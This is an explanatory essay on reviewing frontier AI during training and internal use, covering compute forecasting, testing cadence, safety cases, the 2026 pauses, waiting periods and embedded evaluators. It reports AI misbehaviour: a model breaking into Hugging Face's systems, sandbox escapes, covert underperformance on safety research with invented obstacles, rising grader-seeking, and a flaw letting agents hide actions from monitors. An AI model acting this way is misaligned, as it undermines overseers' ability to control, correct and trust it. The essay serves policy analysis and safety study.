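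But reviewers want to know what the model will be able to do, and they can't infer that directly from the loss. OpenAI also tried to predict how many short programming problems GPT-4 would solve, leaving out the 15 hardest and sorting the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. In another test, models judged whether a bet had been worth taking, regardless of its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

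Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. If a task takes 30 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 4% of the time (0.9^30). At 95% per step it finishes 21% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 74%. Accuracy per step rises smoothly, but someone who counts only finished tasks sees what looks like a sudden new ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps come from this kind of scoring.

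Forecasters can partly get around the problem by predicting the accuracy per step, but small errors in that prediction lead to large errors in the predicted share of tasks completed. If they expect 97% accuracy per step and the true figure is 96% or 98%, the model will finish 29% or 55% of tasks instead of the predicted 40%. Making a pathogen is also a long job that one mistake can ruin, so a sudden rise in scores could reflect a real increase in danger even if it is partly an artefact of the scoring method.

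RL is harder to plan for than pre-training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used the early part of an RL run to predict how well the model would score by the end, but on problems like the ones in training. A reviewer worries at least as much about what else the model learns during the run, such as how to escape its test environment.

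OpenAI's recent record suggests that companies can't yet reliably forecast a model's capabilities. OpenAI has admitted underestimating the research model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Even when it had Astra available to test, it took weeks to determine whether the model had critical cyber ability. On 7 August it said only that it "cannot rule out" this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level.

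### Notice and permission before a run

Governments would have even less evidence than the company, so most rules that apply before or during training rely on the amount of computation, which a company knows in advance. For example, a company with a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, could calculate before training starts that the run would pass 10^26 operations after about 29 days.

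The United States briefly required notice of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report planned or ongoing training runs above 10^26 operations and how they were protecting the model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU still requires developers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass its threshold, which is lower than the US one was. Notice places little burden on a company, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the run.

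Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky runs would provide that power, and would require officials to decide which runs are risky. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, prefers rules that don't depend on such judgements. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests that companies wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or cap the computing used for that research at a fixed amount. One version sets the cap at 10% of the level at the end of 2026. An inspector could check compliance with such rules without understanding the model, but the rules would slow harmless research as much as dangerous research.

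In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the leading companies together with government intervention, and promised concrete proposals on pace. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the proposal that followed, in which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each shared threshold before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold.

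A big advantage of perplexity is that developers could often tell before starting a run whether it would cross the threshold, because they can forecast the loss well and perplexity is the loss in another form (e^*L* when the loss is in natural units). For example, a fall in loss from 1.9 to 1.8 lowers perplexity from 6.7 to 6.0. But RL can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in how dangerous they are. OpenAI hasn't proposed a value for the threshold yet.

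In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that several established practices haven't kept up. AISI plans to work out better practices with AI companies rather than ask for permission rules. Those practices might later inform formal standards.

### How often to test an unfinished model

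OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, scheduled tests for dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computation used in training doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective computation also counts improvements in method. Anthropic's policy of the same year called for tests at every fourfold increase, and every three months. OpenAI's 2025 version replaced the schedule with checkpoints chosen case by case.

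If reviewers test a model each time its training computation doubles, the gaps between tests grow longer as the run continues. Suppose a company trains a model with eight times the computation of its last one, at a steady rate over 80 days. Tests at each doubling beyond the last model's computation fall on days 20, 40 and 80. If reviewers test at each fourfold increase instead, they test the model on day 40 and not again until the run is over. Under either schedule, the last test that could change the run comes on day 40, when half of the training is still to come.

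A new ability could easily develop in a gap that long. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. It considers it quite possible that a significant change could occur over a threefold increase or less, so it prefers OpenAI's interval of one doubling to Anthropic's wider interval.

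Reviewers can compensate for gaps between tests by acting before a model's measured score reaches the danger threshold. Suppose the share of novices that a model could guide through a dangerous laboratory task rises by 10 percentage points with each doubling of training compute, and testers tend to underestimate that share by 15 points. If they test at each doubling, they would have to act when the measured share is 25 points below the threshold. If they test at each fourfold increase, they would have to act at 35 points below, and would stop more models that were never going to cross the threshold. Frequent tests therefore reduce false alarms as well as misses, provided the tests are cheap enough to run often.

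The underestimate in this example is realistic, because unfinished models often look weaker than they are. A model in the middle of pre-training hasn't learned to follow instructions, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. OpenAI's 2023 framework dealt with this by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous ability before testing it. Even so, Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can bring out every ability that internet users will after release, so developers should set their thresholds lower.

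Developers usually make smaller changes to a model's weights towards the end of a training run, which improves its predictions. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) notes that intermediate results from a long run therefore look worse than the final results of a shorter run on the same amount of data. To test the model fairly, reviewers can ask engineers to copy a checkpoint, finish training the copy quickly, and test that. This takes extra computing power but doesn't interrupt the main run.

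### Reviewing tasks and rewards

In RL, reviewers can examine the tasks before the model attempts them. A good way to start is to try cheating. If a coding task rewards the model when the tests pass, a reviewer can delete the tests, write code that recognises them, or simply report success, and see whether the grader still gives the reward. A model that makes many thousands of attempts will probably find the same tricks. Reviewers also need to know which tools the task supplies and whether any could reach a system outside the experiment.

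OpenAI's list, from August 2026, is similar. For RL runs on its most capable models, OpenAI is improving its reward models (models that score other models' work) to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task. It is training models to be honest about what they did, and trying to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards, graders, tools or oversight. It is also adding training on actions that could harm outside systems.

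Reviewers should also check what the grader receives, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally let graders see models' chain of thought. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a forum post, lists the affected OpenAI models, which include GPT-5.4 Thinking and several versions of the smaller Instant and mini models, but not GPT-5.5. The error therefore affected the training of more than one released model before OpenAI disclosed it in May 2026. OpenAI then corrected the rewards, expanded its automatic detection, and asked Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR to check its analysis.

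Nobody can read every attempt in a large RL run, so reviewers rely on software to flag the worrying ones. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal use, and didn't cover every run that used tools. Its newer system uses small detectors to check the model's internal activity at every token. Anything suspicious goes to larger automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all RL training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its model lines.

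This monitoring also has weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

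### Behaviour that shifts within a run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI compared versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single RL run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then looked at which it chose. Later versions chose what the grader wanted more often.

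Testing only an early version would have given a reviewer too reassuring a result. The run had no safety training, so a company's finished product might not show the same trend. Still, one would expect this trend if RL rewards a model for whatever its grader scores highly, and a company can look for it with fairly little effort by repeating one test on successive checkpoints.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports another shift in a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

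The gap grew during RL, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. It was larger on tasks the model had ethical doubts about, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour, probably because poor work looks much like an honest failure unless someone compares it with the same model's work on something else.

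Even with that comparison, the problem would have been hard to catch early. A tester needs about 490 graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual statistical standard. If the gap had been half as large at an earlier checkpoint, the tester would have needed about 2,160 of each kind. A company that runs a small set of tests at each checkpoint will therefore tend to notice slow changes late.

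Reviewers also have to check how far good behaviour learned in training carries over to other situations. In work on older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. When they trained directly on cases like those in the test, the test score improved but the results of separate audits did not. A company should therefore keep some of its tests away from the people who design the training, or it may approve a model that has only learned to pass the test.

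Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (December 2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has a similar worry, and calls in *An Alien Mind* for stronger safeguards as models become more capable. According to the summary in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), the essay argues that using RL to reward good behaviour works efficiently, but only for the kinds of situation that the training covers.

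A checkpoint that passes its tests has shown good behaviour only at that point in training and in situations like those tested. Kutasov's result suggests that developers can extend the good behaviour further by teaching the reasons behind it, but nobody has shown how much this would help in a long RL run on a frontier model.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In 2026, two leading companies stopped or postponed some of their most important training for safety reasons. In August, OpenAI for the first time paused part of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

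| Announced or begun | Company | What stopped | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | Resumed in steps, under tighter controls |
| August | OpenAI | RL on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Resumed |
| August | OpenAI | The largest planned RL run | Unclear |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of the most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
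| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of the next model, for at least six weeks | Postponed |

The two-week pause in August was only part of the delay. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. It required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model, and removed shared services that an attacker might use to move between systems. When OpenAI described the pause on 18 August, a significant number of Astra and cyber-related jobs were still on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first, so that the delay would mostly affect other work.

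The second pause, in September, followed a research model's unauthorised internet access and did some measurable good, including for people unconnected to OpenAI. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed. They also led OpenAI to a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

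It is still unclear whether the largest run has started. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training "its most advanced AI models", and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* says this included reinforcement learning. Neither report mentions the run that OpenAI held back in August.

In the long run, monitoring may take more computing time away from training than the pauses do. It uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covers, though the figure varies widely between jobs. Suppose a 90-day RL run spends 70% of its computing on the model's attempts at tasks and the rest on updating the weights. Monitoring the attempts would then add 14% to the run's computing. With no spare chips, the run would take almost 13 days longer, about as long as the August pause, and so would every similar run after it. In return, the company gets a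 chance to catch bad behaviour on any day of the run.

Anthropic delayed earlier, before pre-training began, so it didn't have to pause training partway through. This is the better time to stop if reviewers already know what they want fixed. OpenAI discovered its problems only when its models were working with tools, and a delay before pre-training would probably not have revealed them.

### Safety documents for an RL run

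OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Its first guidelines for these documents cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI expects the guidelines to change.

Using safety cases to review training runs applies an old practice unusually early. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still tie them to the decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended them to decisions about development, including training and fine-tuning. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety assurance in other industries also begins at the start of development and continues until the system goes out of use.

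Long describes the first step as drawing a boundary around the system, usually around the parts its designers control. For an RL run, this might include the model, the grader, the isolated computers the model works on, and the monitors, but not the internet. The developers would then have to argue that the run is acceptably safe under the conditions they expect. They might claim that the model can't reach the internet, and support this with the results of attempted break-outs. They might also claim that monitors would catch an escape soon enough for staff to stop it, and support this with drills.

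Writing the argument down could be useful even if it never becomes very rigorous. OpenAI's models got out of their test environments because of wrong assumptions, and a reviewer can more easily question an assumption that is written down. The document would also set out in advance what should happen if the evidence changes. For instance, a claim that the model can't escape its sandbox should lapse when the model's cyber ability improves.

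A safety case assumes engineers know roughly how their system can fail, but Long argues that applying the method to highly capable AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems. Drawing a boundary around the parts that designers control is less useful if the model can cross it. Safety engineers also usually concentrate on harm from intended use, while an RL run has to be safe even if the model starts working against the people training it. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability adds new complexity.

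Westover thinks this makes safety cases a bad way to set the pace. Nobody knows how to argue convincingly, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let work continue, so companies might carry on much as before, but with the reviewers' approval. Auditors could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

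Westover's other main objection is to safety cases that can only block deployment. Such a review may come too late, since a thief can steal a dangerous model, or the method for making it, before the company deploys anything. OpenAI's version partly answers this objection because it would apply during training. It doesn't answer the first objection, which is probably stronger at that stage because the evidence is weaker than it will be at release.

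### Weak evidence, delay and rivals

Reviewers who stop a run on early evidence will sometimes be wrong. A score at one checkpoint may be a poor guide to the finished model, and tests designed for earlier models may miss new kinds of failure, as OpenAI found with its long-running model in July. Training on a reviewer's signal can also make that signal less reliable, because the model may learn to satisfy the reviewer without behaving any better. It is therefore better to use a pause to collect more evidence than to treat it as a final verdict. OpenAI's decision in August to hold back its biggest run while continuing smaller ones fits this approach.

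A run paused for evidence could wait indefinitely if reviewers demand proof of safety that nobody knows how to produce. Westover, who wants AI development to slow down, accepts that safety cases might stop work for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and might let an adversary build powerful AI first. Before stopping a run, reviewers could list the results that would let it restart, though they may have to revise the list if a test turns up something unexpected.

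How much a company loses by waiting depends partly on what its competitors do. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a two-week pause uses up about a sixth of that lead, and a six-week delay almost half. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its own guardrails good enough to prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later, Anthropic postponed its own training for at least three times as long as OpenAI had.

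According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki's position is that OpenAI will hold back further scaling by itself where necessary, but that only broader measures, including international coordination, can make everyone keep to formal safety standards. If all the leading companies had to meet the same standard, each would lose less by waiting.

Westover considers the competitive danger smaller than it looks, at least between countries. The United States is several months ahead of China, and much Chinese progress builds on American work, so slower American development would also slow China. This argument doesn't apply to competition between American companies. But Westover also argues that a company that accepts the disadvantage of pausing now shows that it is serious, which may make agreement easier. Rivals will find it harder to believe a promise to stop at some future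 danger point, and if the company does stop then, they may have too little time left to negotiate.

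## What changes when review comes before a company uses its own model?

Companies usually start using a new model in their own research weeks or months before they release it. Reviewers who step in before this internal use have a nearly finished model to test, and they can still act before it does real work with access to the company's code and computers.

### Why a release gate can come too late

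In January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued for earlier review in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Its reason was that a company can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful model or using it privately. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them because the main danger is to the people who will use them. The same approach would suit AI if most of the harm came from malicious customers or mass use.

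Someone might steal the model, for instance, and a release test does little to prevent this. Cutting off access also protects less against theft than against misuse by customers or staff, because the weights are still worth stealing when nobody is using them. METR therefore wants companies to secure their weights before they develop more powerful models.

Employees might misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that some employees may have access to a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety filters. This version might explain how to make a pathogen when the public version would refuse. Customers never get the helpful-only version, so testing what the public version refuses wouldn't reveal the danger.

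The model might also pursue goals that nobody intended. METR's examples include a model sabotaging AI research, copying its own weights to outside computers, and persuading or coercing people to support it. A model could do any of this during training or internal use, before release testing begins.

METR recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, monitor that use, and publish how they decide whether to go ahead. It accepts that tests before release can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime, and calls them probably necessary but not sufficient. It emphasised the earlier measures partly because companies had neglected them much more than release tests.

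METR's argument is stronger for misuse and misbehaviour than for theft. The weights exist as soon as training begins, so a review before internal use is also too late to protect them from the start. Delaney and colleagues add that the weights of a model in internal use are probably no easier to steal than those of a public one. A company worried about theft should review its security before training. A review before internal use mainly guards against misuse by staff and misbehaviour by the model.

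### The gap between internal use and release

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. The gap has since shortened, though outsiders often don't know its exact length. For GPT-5, they know only that METR had access for three weeks before release.

Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before letting its staff use it from 24 February 2026. The review included checks for whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

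The gap between internal use and public release may widen again. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release without also delaying development and internal use. If a company adds two months of release tests while its researchers keep using the model, customers are safer, but the company spends two more months building on a model that few outsiders have examined.

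### Harm during internal testing

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that harm can occur as early as internal testing, which is when the break-in happened (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Signs of trouble had begun to appear in late May, but OpenAI's checks on released products didn't cover this testing.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in that conclusion because its business is evaluating models and it wanted to do more of this work inside companies, but the dates support the conclusion.

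Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, news reports described a similar case involving one of Meta's models.

All of these incidents happened during tests, which weakens the case for relying on a single review before internal deployment. Reviewers need test results to decide whether staff may use a model, but the model can do damage during those tests. Someone therefore has to review the test environment before the first dangerous test.

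### What an internal-use risk report contains

American state laws and the EU's Code of Practice give companies little guidance on what to write in their reports on internal use. In a guide from the think tank IAPS, Delaney and colleagues propose a common format. Each report would cover both a model that misbehaves by itself and an employee who misuses it. For each, the company would give evidence on whether the model or employee has the ability, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

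| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tests of research, coding and hacking ability, and of whether it can hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it seems to be unwatched, and past attempts to cheat or exceed its permissions | Its tasks and permissions, and how much its monitors catch |
| An employee | How much more the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do | Staff vetting and records of security violations | How many people have each level of access, and how the company logs their use |

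Some of this evidence comes from a company's ordinary work. The company could report what fraction of programming tasks in its own code the model can complete, or how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. Outsiders could also use these figures to judge how far the company has automated its research, which is otherwise hard for them to find out.

Evidence that the model isn't capable enough to do harm is the most likely of the three kinds to fail as models improve. Evidence that the controls would stop it requires regular attempts to break them. Delaney and colleagues expect the argument to depend mostly on motive in the long run, because a very capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity to do harm. But motive is also the hardest to establish, since some models behave well only when they think someone is testing them.

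A company would write a report whenever it started using a riskier model than any it had released. That could be a more capable model, a helpful-only version, or one trained in a new way that makes its intentions harder to check. If a change or an incident undermined the argument in the last report, the company would have 14 days to update it. It would also report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

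Companies should include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. They would send the part about employees to regulators confidentially, because describing how a company watches its staff could help a dishonest employee.

The 14-day deadline is stricter than Anthropic's 30 days, but staff could still use a new model for two weeks before the full argument was due. Neither deadline helps much unless someone can refuse permission after reading the argument. According to the passages Lifland quotes, Amodei's outline for legislation would require a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally.

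Delaney and colleagues also require a company to argue only that internal use doesn't add meaningfully to the risk from AI systems that are already public, not that it is harmless. This comparison works fairly well for an employee seeking help with a pathogen, since reviewers can ask a public model the same questions. It works less well for sabotage, because no public model has the same access to the company's training code.

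### Three proposals for a waiting period

A company in a hurry can start using a model as soon as the first tests look good, so several people have proposed a minimum wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one for every checkpoint of a new, substantially more capable model. The developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights), then test that checkpoint for a fixed number of days before using it for anything else.

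Amodei's waiting period covers only the work of improving future models. In *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose making companies wait after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research, and their best guess for the wait is nine months.

| Proposal | Length of the wait | What it blocks | What it allows |
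|---|---|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | Further training of the same model |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days at first, and longer if an agency decides so | Using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models | Other uses |
| Lifland and colleagues | Perhaps nine months | Using the model for AI research | Research with older models, and other uses of the new one |

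The hash prevents a developer from testing one model and then using another. annawang would also compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, so that a company couldn't avoid the rule by improving its models in small steps. Amodei's rule might allow this, depending on how the law defined "significantly greater capabilities", because a company could release five modest improvements, none of which counted as significant.

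A longer wait helps most with rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous about once every 30 days of testing, at random times. Testers have about a 3% chance of seeing it in one day, 28% in ten days, 37% in 14 days, 86% in 60 days and 95% in 90 days. They could see it sooner by running many copies at once, but that wouldn't help if the failure appears only in tasks that take weeks. annawang wants the wait to grow over time because more capable models have more problems of this kind.

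All three rules require someone to decide what counts as a permitted use. Under Amodei's rule or the nine-month rule, an auditor would have to distinguish AI research from other work. If an engineer asks the model to speed up a program that serves customers, the same code might also speed up training. annawang's broader ban avoids this problem, but it still permits safety testing, and the Hugging Face incident happened during safety testing.

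A ban on internal use also delays what a company would learn from that use, such as the failures OpenAI found in its long-running model. A company could test longer before giving anyone access and still miss such failures. Letting a few people use the model for low-stakes work during the wait might reveal more, but annawang's rule would forbid this unless it counted as safety testing.

annawang's rule could also discourage safety fixes. Retraining a model to fix a flaw changes its weights, which restarts the wait, so companies might leave small flaws alone. annawang would let the auditor approve one named checkpoint early in an emergency, such as when a company needs a corrected model to stop one that is already doing damage, but not for an ordinary repair.

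annawang considered making developers wait before training the next checkpoint as well, but decided against it. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Their methods would also continue to improve while training stood still, which could lead to a larger jump in ability once it resumed.

### How much time a wait buys

The wait may slow AI development much less than its length suggests. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one.

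Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are based on the generous assumption that the rule applies to every small improvement. Both sets of estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for either.

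Lifland's estimates also suggest that controlling internal use may matter more than postponing a training run. Lifland expects that keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait for every new model would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week postponement of Anthropic's next pre-training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

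A nine-month wait would be much more restrictive than a 60-day one. If a company produced a clearly better model every two months, its researchers would be one model behind with a 60-day wait and four or five behind with a nine-month wait. Lifland and colleagues want the longer wait partly to postpone the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. However, it would also give a company a strong reason to disguise AI research as something else.

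In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes replacing the fixed wait with a rule that companies may use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Outsiders could then see every model that was speeding up the work. But a company that urgently wanted a model for research would have to release it first, which would put more pressure on the reviewers who decide whether it is safe for the public.

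A waiting period gives reviewers time but doesn't by itself let them refuse permission when it ends. The government veto that Amodei proposes would add that power, because it would cover internal deployments as well as training runs.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders have usually tested models through a remote connection, which let them ask a model questions but not see which tools employees gave it or whether anyone read the monitors' alerts. Embedded assessments are supposed to let them check such things. Charnock and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, describe two trials from 2026.

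In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one, changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made anyone much less likely to monitor that activity. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

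In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could question staff, and they asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first set was inadequate. But they couldn't run the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

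Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

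On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

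Transluce has published its terms in detail. The table compares them with Charnock and colleagues' recommendations on the main choices a company and its evaluators must make.

| Choice | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what they can do, and model alignment | Selected alignment tests |
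| Access | The same as employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | A few models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
| Duration and timing | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Independence | Terms agreed in advance | No payment from OpenAI, which must approve the staff |
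| Publication | Detailed reports at least every three months | One report |
| Unresolved concerns | A senior safety employee, then the board, and eventually government | OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee |

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outsiders the same access as employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the promise. OpenAI presents its agreements with the evaluators as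 fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the promise of employee-level access came from Altman rather than the Accord.

### Who controls what the evaluators publish

Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if these cuts seriously affected its conclusions. It will also list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

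Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings. The public will therefore learn least about the models that a review at this stage is meant to examine, and will have to rely on OpenAI's directors to act on any problems the review finds.

Apollo Research has agreed to somewhat different terms, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells the evaluators something important, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can tell readers so.

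Some of these restrictions are reasonable. A description of a monitor's weaknesses could help an attacker, and one employee's remark may be wrong. But employees often know about a problem before anyone has documented it, so requiring the company to confirm what they say could remove some of the earliest warnings. Charnock and colleagues would give the company only a narrow right to redact, leave editorial control with the evaluators, and have them state whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

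### Secrecy, cost and independence

Companies worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets, including by overhearing conversations unrelated to the evaluation. Banks and nuclear plants already deal with this problem by using company-owned devices, locked offices and escorts. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must also wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Under similar rules, an evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than an employee, who may be free to join one directly.

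A company may also fear what the evaluators find. The evaluators' notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a more secretive rival can avoid this risk by not taking part. Charnock and colleagues suggest that an exit clause could let a company withdraw before publication. This might persuade nervous companies to take part, but the public would then mostly see the assessments that had gone well.

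The work takes time on both sides, as engineers, lawyers and security staff have to set up the access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits for companies to outweigh this effort, partly because preventing one serious incident could save a great deal. The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve, since an organisation that sends six people to work in one company's systems for months has fewer left to test other models before release.

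Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks conflicts of interest would probably require METR to withdraw under the rules for accountants. Gyges also considers METR's staff too small, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

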